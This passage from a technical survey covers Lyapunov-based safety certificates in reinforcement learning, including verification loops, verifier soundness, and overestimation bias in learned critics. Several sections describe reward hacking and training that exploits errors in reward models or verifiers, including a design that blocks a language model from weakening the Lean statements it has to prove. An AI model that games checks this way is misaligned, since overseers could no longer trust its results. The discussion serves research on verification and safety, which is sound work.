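3. Among the actions that keep the system inside this set, try one whose outcome is most uncertain.
4. Update the model with the result.

For the thermostat, V is again the number of degrees outside the comfortable band, so V is 8 at 60°F. Suppose the model predicts that one step will bring the temperature to 61°F, give or take 0.3 degrees. V then falls by at least 0.7. The program checks temperatures 0.2 degrees apart, so every temperature is within 0.1 degrees of a checked one. Over that distance, V can change by 0.1 before the step and by about another 0.1 after it, so the program requires a fall of more than 0.2, and 60°F passes. If the error bar were 0.9 degrees, the guaranteed fall would be only 0.1, and the algorithm would have to collect more data before including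 60°F.

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ for a chosen δ, every region the algorithm finds lies within the true region of attraction, and none of its experiments leaves that region. The proof assumes that the error bars are correct at all states and actions at once. For a Gaussian process, this requires a known limit on how irregular the unknown part of the system can be. The proof also assumes known limits on how fast the outputs of the system and the policy can change as their inputs change.

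In the experiment, a small neural network learned to balance a simulated pendulum, starting from a model with too little mass and no friction. After 50 measurements, the estimated safe region had grown considerably and still lay inside the simulator's true safe region, and the pendulum never fell. However, the error bars that the theorem requires were so wide that learning would have been slow, so the researchers used two standard deviations instead. A single normally distributed quantity falls outside such bars about 5% of the time. As Berkenkamp and colleagues acknowledge, the condition then holds with high probability at each state separately, but not at all states together. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the experiment.

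In the experiment, V was the policy's own discounted value function, which, as the previous section explained, may rise along a successful run. The proof is still valid, because the algorithm checks whether V falls, and a poor V only makes the proved region smaller. The grid is a bigger obstacle, because the number of points to check grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### A Lyapunov function for a safety budget

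Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, use a Lyapunov function to limit a cost. In their example, a robot crosses a grid to a destination and may pass through at most five obstacles on average. Let d(x) be the safety cost in state x, which is 1 on an obstacle and 0 elsewhere. L must be non-negative, zero when the run ends, and at most 5 at the start. At every state before the end, it must also satisfy

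d(x) + expected next value of L ≤ L(x)

At each step, L falls on average by at least the obstacle cost the robot incurs. Summing the inequality over a run shows that the expected total cost is at most the starting value of L, which is at most 5.

This function doesn't track whether the robot reaches its destination. On a square without an obstacle, d is zero, so L can stay constant, and a robot that stands still there forever meets the condition at every step. Chow and colleagues assume that every run ends within some fixed number of steps, which a time limit ensures. Only the ordinary reward, which is 1,000 for arriving and −1 for each move, encourages the robot to go to its destination.

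To construct L, the algorithm starts from a policy that is already within budget. Suppose the budget is five obstacles and this policy takes 40 steps and passes through one obstacle on average. Four obstacles of the budget are then unused, or 0.1 per step. The algorithm sets L(x) to the expected number of obstacles remaining plus 0.1 times the expected number of steps remaining, so L is 1 + 4 = 5 at the start. It then looks for the policy with the best reward among those that satisfy the inequality at every state, recomputes L for the new policy, and repeats. If the environment is finite and known and the calculations are exact, every policy in the sequence stays within budget and does at least as well as the one before. The sequence may still stop improving before it reaches the best policy.

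In the neural version, one critic estimates the remaining safety cost and another estimates the remaining number of steps. The policy network imitates the calculated choices at sampled states. The inequality then holds only approximately. If it fails by up to e at each state, the expected cost can exceed the budget by e times the number of steps. In a run of 200 steps with a budget of five obstacles, an error of 0.05 per step could put the expected cost ten obstacles over budget. Training also tends to favor actions whose cost the critic underestimates, because they appear to stay within the budget.

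The experiments used a grid of 625 squares on which 5% of moves didn't go as intended. When the algorithm knew the map, policy iteration (the version described above) stayed within budget at every density of obstacles and earned good rewards. The neural versions saw either the robot's position or a picture of the map. They started from a random policy, so they may not have met the proof's requirement of a safe start. Once they found a safe policy, all later ones stayed safe. A standard method that subtracts a penalty for safety costs from the reward was more likely to go over budget during training. This suggests that the method can tolerate some critic error, but the evidence comes from one small benchmark.

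Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2019), in *Lyapunov-based Safe Policy Optimization for Continuous Control*, extended the method to continuous actions such as motor torques. They correct either the policy's parameters after each update or each action before the robot takes it. They report a better balance of reward and safety than earlier methods on simulated robots and on a real robot navigating indoors. They say the policies remain safe throughout training, "ignoring errors resulting from function approximation". To deal with those errors, they add a fallback update that lowers the safety cost, so in practice the method limits violations of the safety limit but doesn't rule them out.

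### Lyapunov conditions in the training loss

A simpler approach is to penalise violations of the Lyapunov constraint. The algorithm samples states, measures how far V falls short of the required rate of decrease at each one, and adds the average shortfall to the training loss. This approach is common in actor-critic methods, which train a policy and a critic together.

Cirrincione and Fagiolini (2026), in *Learned Lyapunov Certificates for Safe Residual Reinforcement Learning on Euler–Lagrange Systems*, train a robot arm this way. The penalty grows while the average violation is above a chosen limit, which they set at 1.5 times the 75th percentile of the violations under a standard controller, so the method allows some violations by design. They prove that an idealised version of the training settles at a point where the average is within the limit, but this doesn't make V a certificate.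 In the earlier example, where the house's heater cuts out between 50 and 55°F, V fails to decrease at only a few temperatures, so the average violation is small even though a room that starts at 45°F never becomes comfortable.

The paper also claims that the worst violation in the whole region is at most the sample average plus a term that shrinks to zero as the sample grows. This can't be right in general, because the worst violation is above the average unless all violations are equal. Suppose the states lie on a line of length 1, and the violation is 1 at the midpoint, falls linearly to 0 at a distance of 0.1 on either side, and is 0 everywhere else. The average violation is 0.1, so the bound approaches 0.1 as the sample grows, but the worst violation is 1.

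A bound of this type can work if no sample shows a violation, but it would need a very large number of samples. At the paper's stated rate, halving the extra term for a system with 10 state variables takes 4,096 times as many samples. Cirrincione and Fagiolini call the bound vacuous above 10 variables.

*Joint Differential Optimization and Verification for Certified Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Zhan and colleagues, 2022) bases the penalty on a failed proof instead of on sampled states. After each update, a solver looks for a polynomial certificate while allowing every condition to fail by up to some amount c. Training then adjusts the policy to reduce c. If c reaches zero, the conditions are proved for every state in the region, under the equations the algorithm has learned. Until then there is no guarantee, and the search may never succeed, although it found certificates in most of the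 paper's tests. The paper's definition of a Lyapunov function requires only that V is never negative and never rises. The function V = 0 satisfies this for every policy, so proving arrival requires the strict conditions from the previous section.

### Correcting each action

The arm in Cirrincione and Fagiolini's paper also has a *shield*, a filter that corrects the policy's actions before the motors carry them out. For this type of machine, V changes at a rate of a + b·τ, where τ is the torque and a and b depend on the state. The shield requires

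a + b·τ ≤ −αV

for a chosen rate α > 0, and replaces any torque that breaks this rule with the nearest one that obeys it. With a single motor, if b = 2 and the rule requires 2τ ≤ 1, the shield reduces a proposed torque of 3 to 0.5. V then shrinks at least as fast as e^(−αt), whatever the policy proposes.

The proof has three main conditions. The state must stay within the region considered. The equations must be exact, or the shield must add a safety margin that covers their largest error. Wherever b = 0, V must already be falling fast enough, because torque cannot change its rate of decrease there.

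These conditions can't have held throughout the paper's experiments, in which the arm follows a swinging path. The paper defines V so that it is zero only if the joint angles are zero and the arm is exactly on its path. These can't both stay true while the path moves, so V can't keep shrinking towards zero. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the experiments, which test how useful the shield is in practice.

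In tests on a two-joint arm with eight different payloads and ordinary friction, the method beat a standard controller only at 0.4 kg, where its tracking error was 0.19 radians against the controller's 0.42. With no payload, its error was 22.1 radians against 0.50. Cirrincione and Fagiolini trace this mainly to states where b is close to zero. If b is 0.001, correcting V's rate of change by 0.1 takes a torque of 100.

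In a separate comparison at 0.4 kg, the shield with the learned V reduced the error by 41%, while one with a hand-derived V reduced it by 5%. Adding a safety margin for inexact equations made the error 6% larger than the standard controller's. The best-performing version therefore lacked this margin, which the proof for a learned model requires.

### Certificates learned from recorded runs

Boffi, Tu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Stability Certificates from Data*, give a statistical guarantee for a system whose equations are unknown. They record n runs from random starting states and train V to meet its condition with some margin along all of them. If V has k parameters, the probability that it violates the condition anywhere along a new run is at most roughly k/n, apart from logarithmic factors and constants that depend on the system.

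A simplified version of the argument shows where the bound comes from. If a candidate V fails on a fraction p of all runs, the chance that n independent runs all miss the problem is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is at most e^(−pn). If training chooses among N candidates, the chance that any candidate this bad passes all n runs is at most N × e^(−pn). Setting this to 5% gives

p = (ln N + 3)/n

A network with 1,000 parameters of 16 bits each has 2^16,000 possible versions, so ln N is about 11,090. With 50,000 runs, the failure rate is then at most 22% at 95% confidence.

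Direct tests give much better figures. Boffi and colleagues simulated a four-legged robot that receives a random push and returns to standing under a hand-tuned controller. They trained V on 50,000 runs and tested it on 10,000 new ones. The upper limit on the failure rate, at 99% confidence, was typically 1.11%. When they instead set aside a tenth of the 50,000 runs for testing, the limit was 1.99%. A failure here means that V didn't decrease as required at some point in a run, not that the robot fell over.

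Boffi and colleagues also use the failure rate to limit where V can fail. If runs that start close together stay close together, V can fail only within a ball around the goal or in a strip at the edge of the region. By their formula, halving the ball's radius takes 4ᵖ times as many runs for a system with p state variables, or 4,096 times as many for six variables.

### Training the policy against a learned certificate

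The bound on new runs assumes a fixed system, including a fixed policy. It no longer holds if a designer then trains the policy to lower V, because the recorded runs show only how V behaves along the old policy's paths. Suppose V is 3 in most states near a wall but mistakenly dips to 1 where the robot leans against the wall. The old policy never leads the robot there, so V's failure rate is zero. A policy trained to lower V may well steer the robot into the dip and keep it there, because every way out raises V, and the failure rate could then be 100%.

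Training also selected the new policy for its effect on V, so the policy is not independent of V. A frozen reward model becomes unreliable as a target for the same reason. Cirrincione and Fagiolini warn that a certificate trained only on past data may fail at states that later policies reach. They therefore take half of the training states for V from the policy's own data, a third at random from the whole region, and a sixth from a search for violations.

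Continuing to train V alongside the policy may keep the policy close to its old behaviour. On a simulated seven-joint arm, Cirrincione and Fagiolini resumed training from a saved policy and V in nine variants. Seven used different rewards, one lowered the friction, and one used a model of the arm with the wrong mass. All nine runs ended with nearly the same tracking error, between 0.178 and 0.186 radians, and the shield overrode about 70% of the actions. With one changed reward, resuming from the saved pair gave an error of 0.178 radians and 71% of actions overridden, while training from scratch gave 0.165 radians and 36%. They conclude that V had adapted to the old policy and that the shield then penalised departures from it. They recommend retraining V from scratch whenever the reward or the task changes.

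A designer can restore a statistical guarantee by freezing both the policy and V and recording new runs that play no part in training. If 300 independent runs show no violation, the failure rate is at most 1%, at 95% confidence, for starting states from the same distribution. If the designer retrains after each failed test and tests up to ten versions, each on 300 new runs, the limit for a version that passes rises to about 1.8%, because a bad version is more likely to pass by luck in ten tries than in one.

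## Computer-checked certificates for trained controllers

A test on 300 fresh runs can show that a system fails at most 1% of the time. Proving that it succeeds from every state in a region requires writing down the system's equations and running a verifier that checks the conditions on V everywhere. The first candidate for V usually fails this check, so researchers use the failures to train a better one.

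### The learner and the verifier

The standard method is a loop, which computer scientists call counterexample-guided synthesis:

1. Train a neural network V, and often the controller too, to meet the conditions at sampled states. (Control engineers call a policy a controller.)
2. Run a verifier that searches the whole region for a state where a condition fails.
3. If it finds one, add that state to the training data and go back to step 1.
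4. If it proves that there is none, stop. V is now a certificate for that controller.

*Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions* (Ledesma Martin and Pauli, 2026) notes that the loop often fails if the controller and V both start out random. A random controller can make the system unstable, and then no V can pass verification. The paper's method first trains the controller to imitate a standard linear one, then fits V to it, and only then trains the two together. A quick gradient search also looks for violations during training, but it can miss some, so only the verifier can end the loop.

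The form of V affects how many rounds the loop takes. One design, the PLNet, passes the state x through a network G that can stretch or shrink distances only within fixed limits. V is half the squared distance between G(x) and G(0), so it is zero at the goal and positive everywhere else, however G is trained. The verifier then only has to check that V falls. On a simulated pendulum, the PLNet passed in the first round in all five training runs, while an ordinary network needed 5.4 rounds on average.

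### How a verifier covers infinitely many states

A *satisfiability solver* takes a formula that describes a counterexample, such as "x is in the region, x is not the goal, and V does not fall at x". If the solver proves that the formula has no solution, the condition holds everywhere in the region. Some solvers handle sines and exponentials by allowing a small tolerance δ. Cao, Song and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM2Cert* that such a solver can still prove that no counterexample exists. But an answer of "δ-satisfiable" guarantees only that a slightly loosened formula has a solution, so there may not be a real violation.

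*Mixed-integer programming* uses the structure of common neural networks. A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and 0 otherwise, so the network is a linear function once we fix which units are on. The program adds a 0-or-1 variable for each unit that could be on or off, then maximizes the change in V over all states. If the maximum is negative, V falls everywhere. With 30 undecided units there are about a billion on-off patterns, so the method depends on ruling out most of them early. Ledesma Martin and Pauli also replace the system's curved equations with linear upper and lower bounds. Their proofs remain valid, but the verifier can report a violation that doesn't exist.

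*Bound propagation* calculates limits on a network's output from limits on its input. Suppose V(x) = x, the next state is 0.6x, and x is between 1 and 2. The next value of V is at most 1.2 and the present value is at least 1, so these limits allow V to rise by 0.2. They are too loose because they combine the next value for x = 2 with the present value for x = 1. *Branching* fixes this by splitting the range. Between 1 and 1.5, the change is at most 0.9 − 1 = −0.1, and between 1.5 and 2 it is at most 1.2 − 1.5 = −0.3, which proves that V decreases over the whole range. The leading tools keep linear bounds in x instead of plain intervals, so they split less often.

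The same example shows why the check fails at the goal itself. On an interval from 0 to w, the bound on the change is 0.6w, which is positive however small w is. About 30 intervals cover the range from 1 down to 0.000001, but no finite number of intervals reaches 0. Many verifiers therefore leave out a small zone around the goal.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the region into the pieces on which a ReLU network V is linear. It lists all the pieces and checks each one separately, in parallel. On a single piece, V has a constant slope and is positive everywhere if it is positive at the corners, so only the system's own equations are still nonlinear. The paper also proves that the general problem is co-NP-complete. If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, no algorithm can solve every case quickly.

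### From 2019 to late 2026

Much of this work goes back to *Neural Lyapunov Control* by Chang, Roohi and Gao (2019), which trained a controller and a Lyapunov function together and checked them with a satisfiability solver. As Ledesma Martin and Pauli recount, Dai and colleagues used mixed-integer programming in 2021 for systems whose equations are themselves neural networks. Wu and colleagues extended this to other nonlinear systems in 2023, and Yang and colleagues used bound propagation with branching instead in 2024.

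Ledesma Martin and Pauli tested two systems with two state variables each, using controllers with only 177 parameters. Training and checking took between one and six minutes on average. For the pendulum, the verifier had to prove that V falls throughout a square with an area of 576, in units of angle times speed. The PLNet's certified region of attraction averaged 132, or 23% of the square, because a sublevel set counts only if it fits inside the square. They then checked wider and wider rings around the square without retraining, and the average grew to 821. An ordinary network reached 194 and a simple quadratic function reached 324.

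The pendulum was an easy case because its motor can exert about eight times the largest torque that gravity can. For the second system, a vehicle following a circular path, the quadratic function ended with the largest region, averaging 56 against 24 for the PLNet. A neural network is therefore not always the best choice for V.

Yarbrough and colleagues compared their loop with two earlier tools, FOSSIL and LyZNet, and with a 2025 method by Li and colleagues that uses bound propagation. The table gives the average time in seconds to find and verify a certificate, with a one-hour limit.

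| System | State variables | FOSSIL | LyZNet | Li and colleagues | Hyperlyve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, neural controller | 2 | 703 | 318 | 595 | 11 |
| Lorenz equations, no controller | 3 | Timed out | 251 | 425 | 43 |
| Two-link arm, neural controller | 4 | Timed out | Timed out | Failed | 3,194 |
| Epidemic model, no controller | 5 | 112 | Not run | Not run | 10 |
| Epidemic model, no controller | 10 | Timed out | Not run | Not run | 77 |

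The hardest case with a trained controller has only four state variables and covers joint angles within 22.5° of the target. Its controller has four layers of 64 units. The ten-variable result is for a model of an epidemic that dies out without any control. The comparison also mixes two kinds of result, since Hyperlyve and FOSSIL check a whole box of states while the other two certify a region of attraction. A box where V falls can be several times larger than the region from which V proves convergence, as the pendulum with its area of 576 shows.

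The annual competition for neural-network verifiers includes a Lyapunov benchmark, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. The benchmark uses a simulated drone with six state variables, and each of its 80 problems covers the states between two values of the Lyapunov function V. Two tools, α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck, solved all 80, proving 68 and finding counterexamples for the other 12. The time limit averaged less than half a minute per problem. No other tool proved any of the 68, though two found some of the counterexamples. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding agent, came second overall in the competition.

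A network's size is a poor guide to how hard it is to verify. In the same competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image classifier with 138 million parameters. But when Yarbrough and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN the certificate for the four-variable arm, it timed out after an hour. Hyperlyve, whose own loop had produced that certificate, checked it in 143 seconds. The image properties concern small changes to particular pictures, whereas a certificate has to hold across the whole region.

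### Systems with chance

*Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates* (Badings, Koops and colleagues, 2024) used the loop to prove probabilities of up to 99.9999% that a system reaches its target without entering an unsafe state. Two years earlier, the highest probability that Žikelić and colleagues had proved on their own tasks was 93.3%.

Verifiers for such systems usually check V at grid points and use a limit on its slope to cover the states in between. To certify a 99.9999% probability of avoiding the unsafe states, a standard certificate has to rise from at most 1 at the start to at least 1/(1 − 0.999999) = 1,000,000 at the unsafe states. This makes V extremely steep, so the grid has to be extremely fine. Badings and colleagues instead train the network to output the logarithm of V, which only has to rise from 0 to 13.8.

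The draughty house shows how much this helps. The certificate that doubled with each degree of cooling has a slope of about 710 per degree at 50°F, where the pipes freeze. The slope of its logarithm is 0.69 everywhere. The condition on the expected next value also changes, to

log(expected next value of e^L) ≤ L − ε

where L is the logarithm of V. In the house, the left-hand side is lower than L by 0.22 at every temperature, so the same margin holds across the whole grid. Badings and colleagues also calculate tighter limits on the networks' slopes and refine the grid only where a finer one could settle the question.

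Later certificates, including those of Neustroev and colleagues and of Abate and colleagues, cover goals beyond a first arrival at the target.

### Certificates written by language models

Cao and colleagues use a language model instead of gradient descent to produce a candidate V. The model writes V as a formula, along with a controller if the task needs one. Their program splits the conditions into separate statements and sends most of them to satisfiability solvers. The rest go to Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. The language model also writes the Lean proofs and gets the error messages when a proof fails.

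In one example, a system with two variables starts within 0.6 of the origin and must stay out of a disc of radius 1 around the point (2, 2). The model proposed a controller and the function

W = 1 − x₁² − x₂²

which is positive inside the unit circle and negative in the unsafe disc. The system can't leave the circle if W is always rising on it. Solvers proved three of the four conditions, but timed out on this last one because it contains a cosine. The model's third attempt at a Lean proof succeeded, showing that W rises at a rate of at least 0.3 everywhere on the circle.

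The method proved 81 of 105 benchmark problems, which include stability and safety tasks. It proved 63 in a single attempt with no feedback, 57 with only solvers, and 60 with only Lean. On the 51 problems that at least one of five earlier methods could handle, those methods found certificates for 19 and the language model found them for 40. Only 11 of the earlier methods' 19 certificates passed a second check under the exact conditions, without tolerances or excluded zones.

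These certificates and controllers are all formulas, and the model could choose the controllers. Certifying an already trained neural controller is a different problem, because the verifier has to work with that network as given.

### Training against a sound verifier

The loop trains V on exactly the states where the verifier found violations, for as many rounds as needed. Training repeatedly against a frozen reward model tends to produce reward hacking, because the model is accurate only on average and training exploits its errors. A verifier is *sound* if it never accepts a candidate that violates the conditions, no matter how many candidates the learner tries or how it produces them.

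The more candidates a learner tries, the more likely it is that a bad one will pass a test on sampled runs by luck.

Cao and colleagues designed their system to stop the language model from getting a proof accepted by weakening the statement or assuming the conclusion. The model can write only the body of a Lean proof and can't change the statement to be proved. The system also rejects placeholders for missing steps and any axioms beyond Lean's standard ones.

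Even if a verification algorithm is sound, the program that implements it can have bugs. In the 2026 competition, the organisers penalised eight of the thirteen tools for incorrect results or missing counterexamples. The counts ranged from 1 for α,β-CROWN, which solved more than 3,000 problems, to 955 for an early version of a new tool. Some of these were false alarms, which only waste time. False proofs are more serious and harder to notice, since the organisers usually don't know the right answer and rely on another tool to find a counterexample. Long training against a verifier with this kind of bug could find the bug, just as it finds errors in a reward model. Ladner and colleagues hope that future competitions will require tools to output proofs that a separate program can check. In Lean, a small core program already checks every proof.

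Rounding is another source of error. The theory assumes exact arithmetic, but on a computer the sign of a very small change in V can depend on the order of the calculations. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that violated the stated limits by up to a small tolerance, so a tool that proved a property and a tool that "disproved" it could both count as correct. The 2026 rules give full credit to a counterexample if the network's output misses the limits only by a small amount, but such a counterexample no longer invalidates another tool's proof.

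### Limits of a proof

A proof applies only to the equations given to the verifier. The competition's drone benchmark models the drone's physics with a small neural network fitted to the real equations, so the proofs apply to that approximation. Ledesma Martin and Pauli check a pendulum simulated in steps of 0.05 seconds, while a real pendulum moves continuously.

A certificate with some margin can tolerate a small modelling error. Suppose V(x) = |x| and the model gives the next state as 0.6x, but the real next state can differ from this by up to 0.02. V then falls by at least 0.4|x| − 0.02, which is positive only when |x| is above 0.05. The system still gets to within about 0.05 of the goal and stays there, but the proof no longer shows that it gets any closer. The fall guaranteed by the model shrinks toward zero near the goal, so even a tiny error eventually exceeds it.

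The excluded zones have a similar effect. Yarbrough and colleagues leave out states within 0.000001 of the goal. They put the radius of the excluded zone at about 0.0001 for FOSSIL, 0.01 for LyZNet and, after rescaling, 0.1 for Li and colleagues. The controller could do anything inside the zone, including circling the goal forever or leaving it. Ledesma Martin and Pauli therefore claim only practical stability, which means that the system stays near the goal, and only under further conditions.

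The goal must also be the intended one. If the thermostat's equations track the thermometer reading instead of the room temperature, a verifier could correctly prove that the reading reaches 70 even for a policy that points the heater at the thermometer. A sound verifier doesn't prevent this error, because soundness guarantees only that the proof is valid for the goal it was given.

Finally, a certificate can stop applying when the system changes. If wear or a heavier load turns 0.6x into 1.1x, the state moves away from the goal at every step. The old proof is still correct, but only for the old equations. A designer can check the old V against the new equations before training another one. When this works, it is much faster. For the two-link arm, the check took 143 seconds and the whole loop took 3,194. But someone has to notice that the system has changed, because the certificate does not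 detect this.

### Statistical estimates for larger systems

For systems with dozens or hundreds of state variables, some researchers do not try to check every state. *SCORE* (Zanotta, Stinis and Drgoňa, 2026) estimates the largest rate at which V changes anywhere in the region. If that rate is negative, V falls everywhere in the region. The method runs many searches from random states, each moving toward higher rates with some random noise. It then groups the results into blocks and keeps the highest rate in each. Under certain assumptions, these maxima follow a known family of distributions with a finite upper end. The method estimates that upper end and accepts V if a high-confidence upper limit on it is below zero.

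Zanotta and colleagues applied this to a system with 500 variables at a nominal confidence of 99.99%. In that test, V was a simple quadratic form, not a deep network. The confidence level depends on two main assumptions, that the searches have explored the region thoroughly and that the highest rate occurs at isolated points, not along a ridge or plateau. They acknowledge that a finite number of searches can't in general confirm the first assumption, and they call the result a conditional certificate.

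The first assumption is hard to meet in 500 dimensions. A set of states that spans 90% of the range of every variable fills only 0.9⁵⁰⁰ of the region's volume, about 1 part in 10²³. Random starting points practically never land in it, so the searches find a violation there only if the slope outside the set leads them into it.

Testing fresh runs, as Boffi and colleagues did, requires much weaker assumptions than SCORE, and the number of variables doesn't matter. But it only gives an upper bound on how often failures occur. SCORE is meant to show that V falls everywhere, which requires stronger assumptions about the unvisited states.

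Neither method is as safe to train against as a sound verifier. If a designer kept retraining V until SCORE accepted it, the training could favour functions whose violations lie in places the searches rarely reach. One tool in the 2026 competition, SobolBox, also relied on searching samples, and its developer describes its proofs as "high-confidence but unsound". On a benchmark of 21 problems about generated images, it got 19 right and the organisers penalised it on the other two.

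## Experiments on learned critics

In most reinforcement learning, no verifier checks the critic. The policy moves toward the actions with the highest estimated values, and the critic tends to overestimate those actions. Researchers can measure the error by running the policy and comparing its actual return with the critic's prediction.

### Why the highest estimate is too high

Suppose ten actions all have a true value of 0, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the ten averages 1.54 too high. The average excess is 0.56 with two actions and 2.51 with a hundred. Researchers call this overestimation *maximisation bias*.

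The highest of several value estimates can be too high even when their errors aren't independent. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning* (van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, 2015) proves that if ten actions are equally good, and the errors in their estimated values sum to zero and have an average square of 1, the highest estimate is at least 1/3 too high. But the bias disappears when one action is far better than the rest, because the policy then picks that action whatever the errors are.

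Most critics also *bootstrap*, meaning they learn each estimate from later estimates. As in the Q-learning described earlier, the training target is the reward plus γ times the highest estimate in the next state. With γ = 0.99 and ten equally good actions in every state, the first target is 0.99 × 1.54 = 1.52 too high. One step further back, the target includes that error plus a new one, so it is 0.99 × (1.54 + 1.52) = 3.03 too high. Ten steps back the error is 14.6, and it approaches 152 on very long paths.

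This error matters because it grows with distance from the goal. The policy only compares estimates, so an error of the same size everywhere would be harmless. Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when the error reverses the order of the states. Suppose reaching the goal earns 1 and each maximisation adds 0.1, as it does with five equally good actions and errors spread evenly between −0.15 and 0.15. With γ = 0.95, the estimate one step before the final move is 0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045, and the one before that is 1.09, so the estimates rise as the robot moves away from the goal. In this worst case, learning should fail for any γ above 1/1.1, or about 0.91.

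Thrun and Schwartz tested this on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal by going around an obstacle. With the most successful function type they tried, learning failed completely when γ was 0.98 or higher. One of the neural networks often gave estimates 10 or more above their targets, although no true value could be above 1.

### Two critics on Atari games

van Hasselt, in *Double Q-learning*, proposed in 2010 to let one critic choose the action and another estimate its value. In the ten-action example, the second critic's error has nothing to do with the choice, so it averages zero.

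However, the estimate can now be too low. Suppose two actions are worth 1 and 0, and both critics have standard normal errors. The first critic picks the worse action 24% of the time, so the second critic's estimate of the chosen action averages 0.76, although the better action is worth 1. A single critic's highest estimate would average 1.20.

In 2015, van Hasselt and colleagues applied the idea to DQN, a Q-learning algorithm that uses a deep neural network to play Atari video games from screen images. Their Double DQN saves computation by using an older copy of the network as the second critic. They trained on each game for 200 million frames and compared the estimates with the discounted returns of the best learned policy.

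DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games, sometimes enormously. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, scores fell just as the estimates began to rise sharply. Double DQN's estimates were much closer to the achieved returns. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score was 93.5% for DQN and 114.7% for Double DQN.

Only the training target differed between the two algorithms, and the other settings had been tuned for DQN, so this is good evidence that overestimation was harming the policies, though not all of them. DQN played Pong optimally while slightly overestimating its returns, and on Centipede switching to Double DQN lowered the score from 63% to 21%. The older copy also shares many of the current network's errors, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes Double DQN as only a partial remedy.

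### Overestimation in actor-critic methods

A robot's motor torques vary continuously, so an algorithm can't list every action and take the highest estimate. Actor-critic methods instead adjust the policy in small steps toward actions that the critic scores higher. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, prove that under some basic assumptions these updates also produce overestimates.

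They measured the effect with DDPG, a standard actor-critic algorithm, on a simulated one-legged hopper and a two-legged walker. During training they averaged the critic's estimates over 10,000 states and compared the result with the average discounted return of 1,000 runs under the current policy. The estimates were clearly too high on both tasks.

Another of their tests separates the critic's own errors from the effect of training a policy on them. With a fixed policy, the critic's estimates settled down however quickly its training targets changed, but quickly changing targets made the estimates diverge when the policy was learning from the critic.

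Using an older copy of the critic barely helped, because the policy changes so slowly that the old and new critics are nearly the same. Fujimoto and colleagues therefore train two critics and use the smaller of their two estimates in the training target. In the ten-action example, if one critic chooses the action and the two are independent, the smaller estimate is only 0.05 too low on average. But if one action is obviously best, there is no maximisation bias to cancel, and the smaller estimate is 0.56 too low. Bootstrapping carries this error backwards too, but Fujimoto and colleagues prefer underestimates to overestimates because the policy avoids underrated actions, so those errors spread less.

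Removing the minimum from the full algorithm, TD3, lowered the average return over ten runs from 4,185 to 850 for a four-legged robot and from 4,565 to 2,579 for the walker. On a fourth task, HalfCheetah, the average return rose slightly, from 9,533 to 9,793.

### Critics fitted to fixed data

Suppose a critic estimates an action's value at 5 when it is really 0, and the action with the next highest estimate is correctly valued at 1. A policy that learns online tries the overrated action and gets a return of 0. If each try moves the estimate halfway toward the result, the estimate falls to 2.5, 1.25 and then 0.625, and the policy switches to the better action. In *offline* reinforcement learning, which uses only recorded data, the policy can't try the action during training. The estimate stays at 5, and bootstrapping spreads the error to every state from which the policy could reach that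 action.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, call this *extrapolation error*. They trained DDPG on three fixed sources of data for the simulated hopper:

- a million steps recorded with a lot of random noise in the actions, to cover many situations;
- the experience of another DDPG learner, which both learners trained on at the same time;
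- a million steps from an expert policy.

In all three cases, the offline learner did much worse than the policy that collected the data. The shared-data experiment is the most informative because both learners used the same algorithm and the same data, but only one of them chose the actions in the data. That learner's estimates stayed stable, while the other's diverged. With the expert data, the offline learner soon switched from the expert's actions to others whose value it overestimated, and it failed to learn the task.

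Trying the overrated actions doesn't always correct the estimates. DQN, which learned online, still overestimated in every game. According to *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026), one reason is that a reward for an action in one state also raises the network's estimate for that action in similar states. Those estimates then enter later training targets. *A Tutorial* (2025) adds that overrating unfamiliar actions can help a learner explore, but can also make the network's parameters grow so large that it loses its ability to learn.

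### Staying near the data

Fujimoto and colleagues proposed a remedy for offline learning that restricts the choice of actions. A generative model produces actions similar to those in the data, a second network adjusts them slightly, and the policy takes the one the critic rates highest. For small deterministic environments and data recorded as whole runs, they prove that, from any recorded state, the best policy using only recorded actions does at least as well as the policy that collected the data.

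In experiments, the method matched or beat the policy that collected the data on every task. It also did much better than an expert whose actions were random 30% of the time and noisy the rest. However, the method can't find good actions that are unlike those in the data. Plain imitation also did better than the method on the clean expert data.

### Pessimistic critics

Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, leave the policy free and change the critic. Their method, CQL, adds a term to the critic's training loss:

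α × (average estimate for the policy's actions − average estimate for the data's actions)

For a single decision with no later steps, setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

estimate = true value − α × (π/β − 1)

where π is the policy's probability of choosing the action and β is the action's share of the data. If the policy chooses an action 90% of the time and the data contain it 10% of the time, its estimate is 8α too low. If there is only one other action, its estimate is 0.89α too high. The policy's average value is therefore 7.1α too low. As *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) points out, this gap is α times the χ² divergence between the two sets of choices.

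Kumar and colleagues prove that with a large enough α, the critic's average estimate for the policy is at most its true value. The proof covers tables of values, linear functions and some neural networks, but not deep networks in general. They therefore measured the predicted value minus the true value on three sets of hopper data, and the table gives the results. BEAR is an earlier method that keeps the policy near the data.

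| Source of the data | CQL | Minimum of 2 critics | Minimum of 20 critics | BEAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediocre and expert policies | −43 | 3.7 million | 24,000 | 66 |
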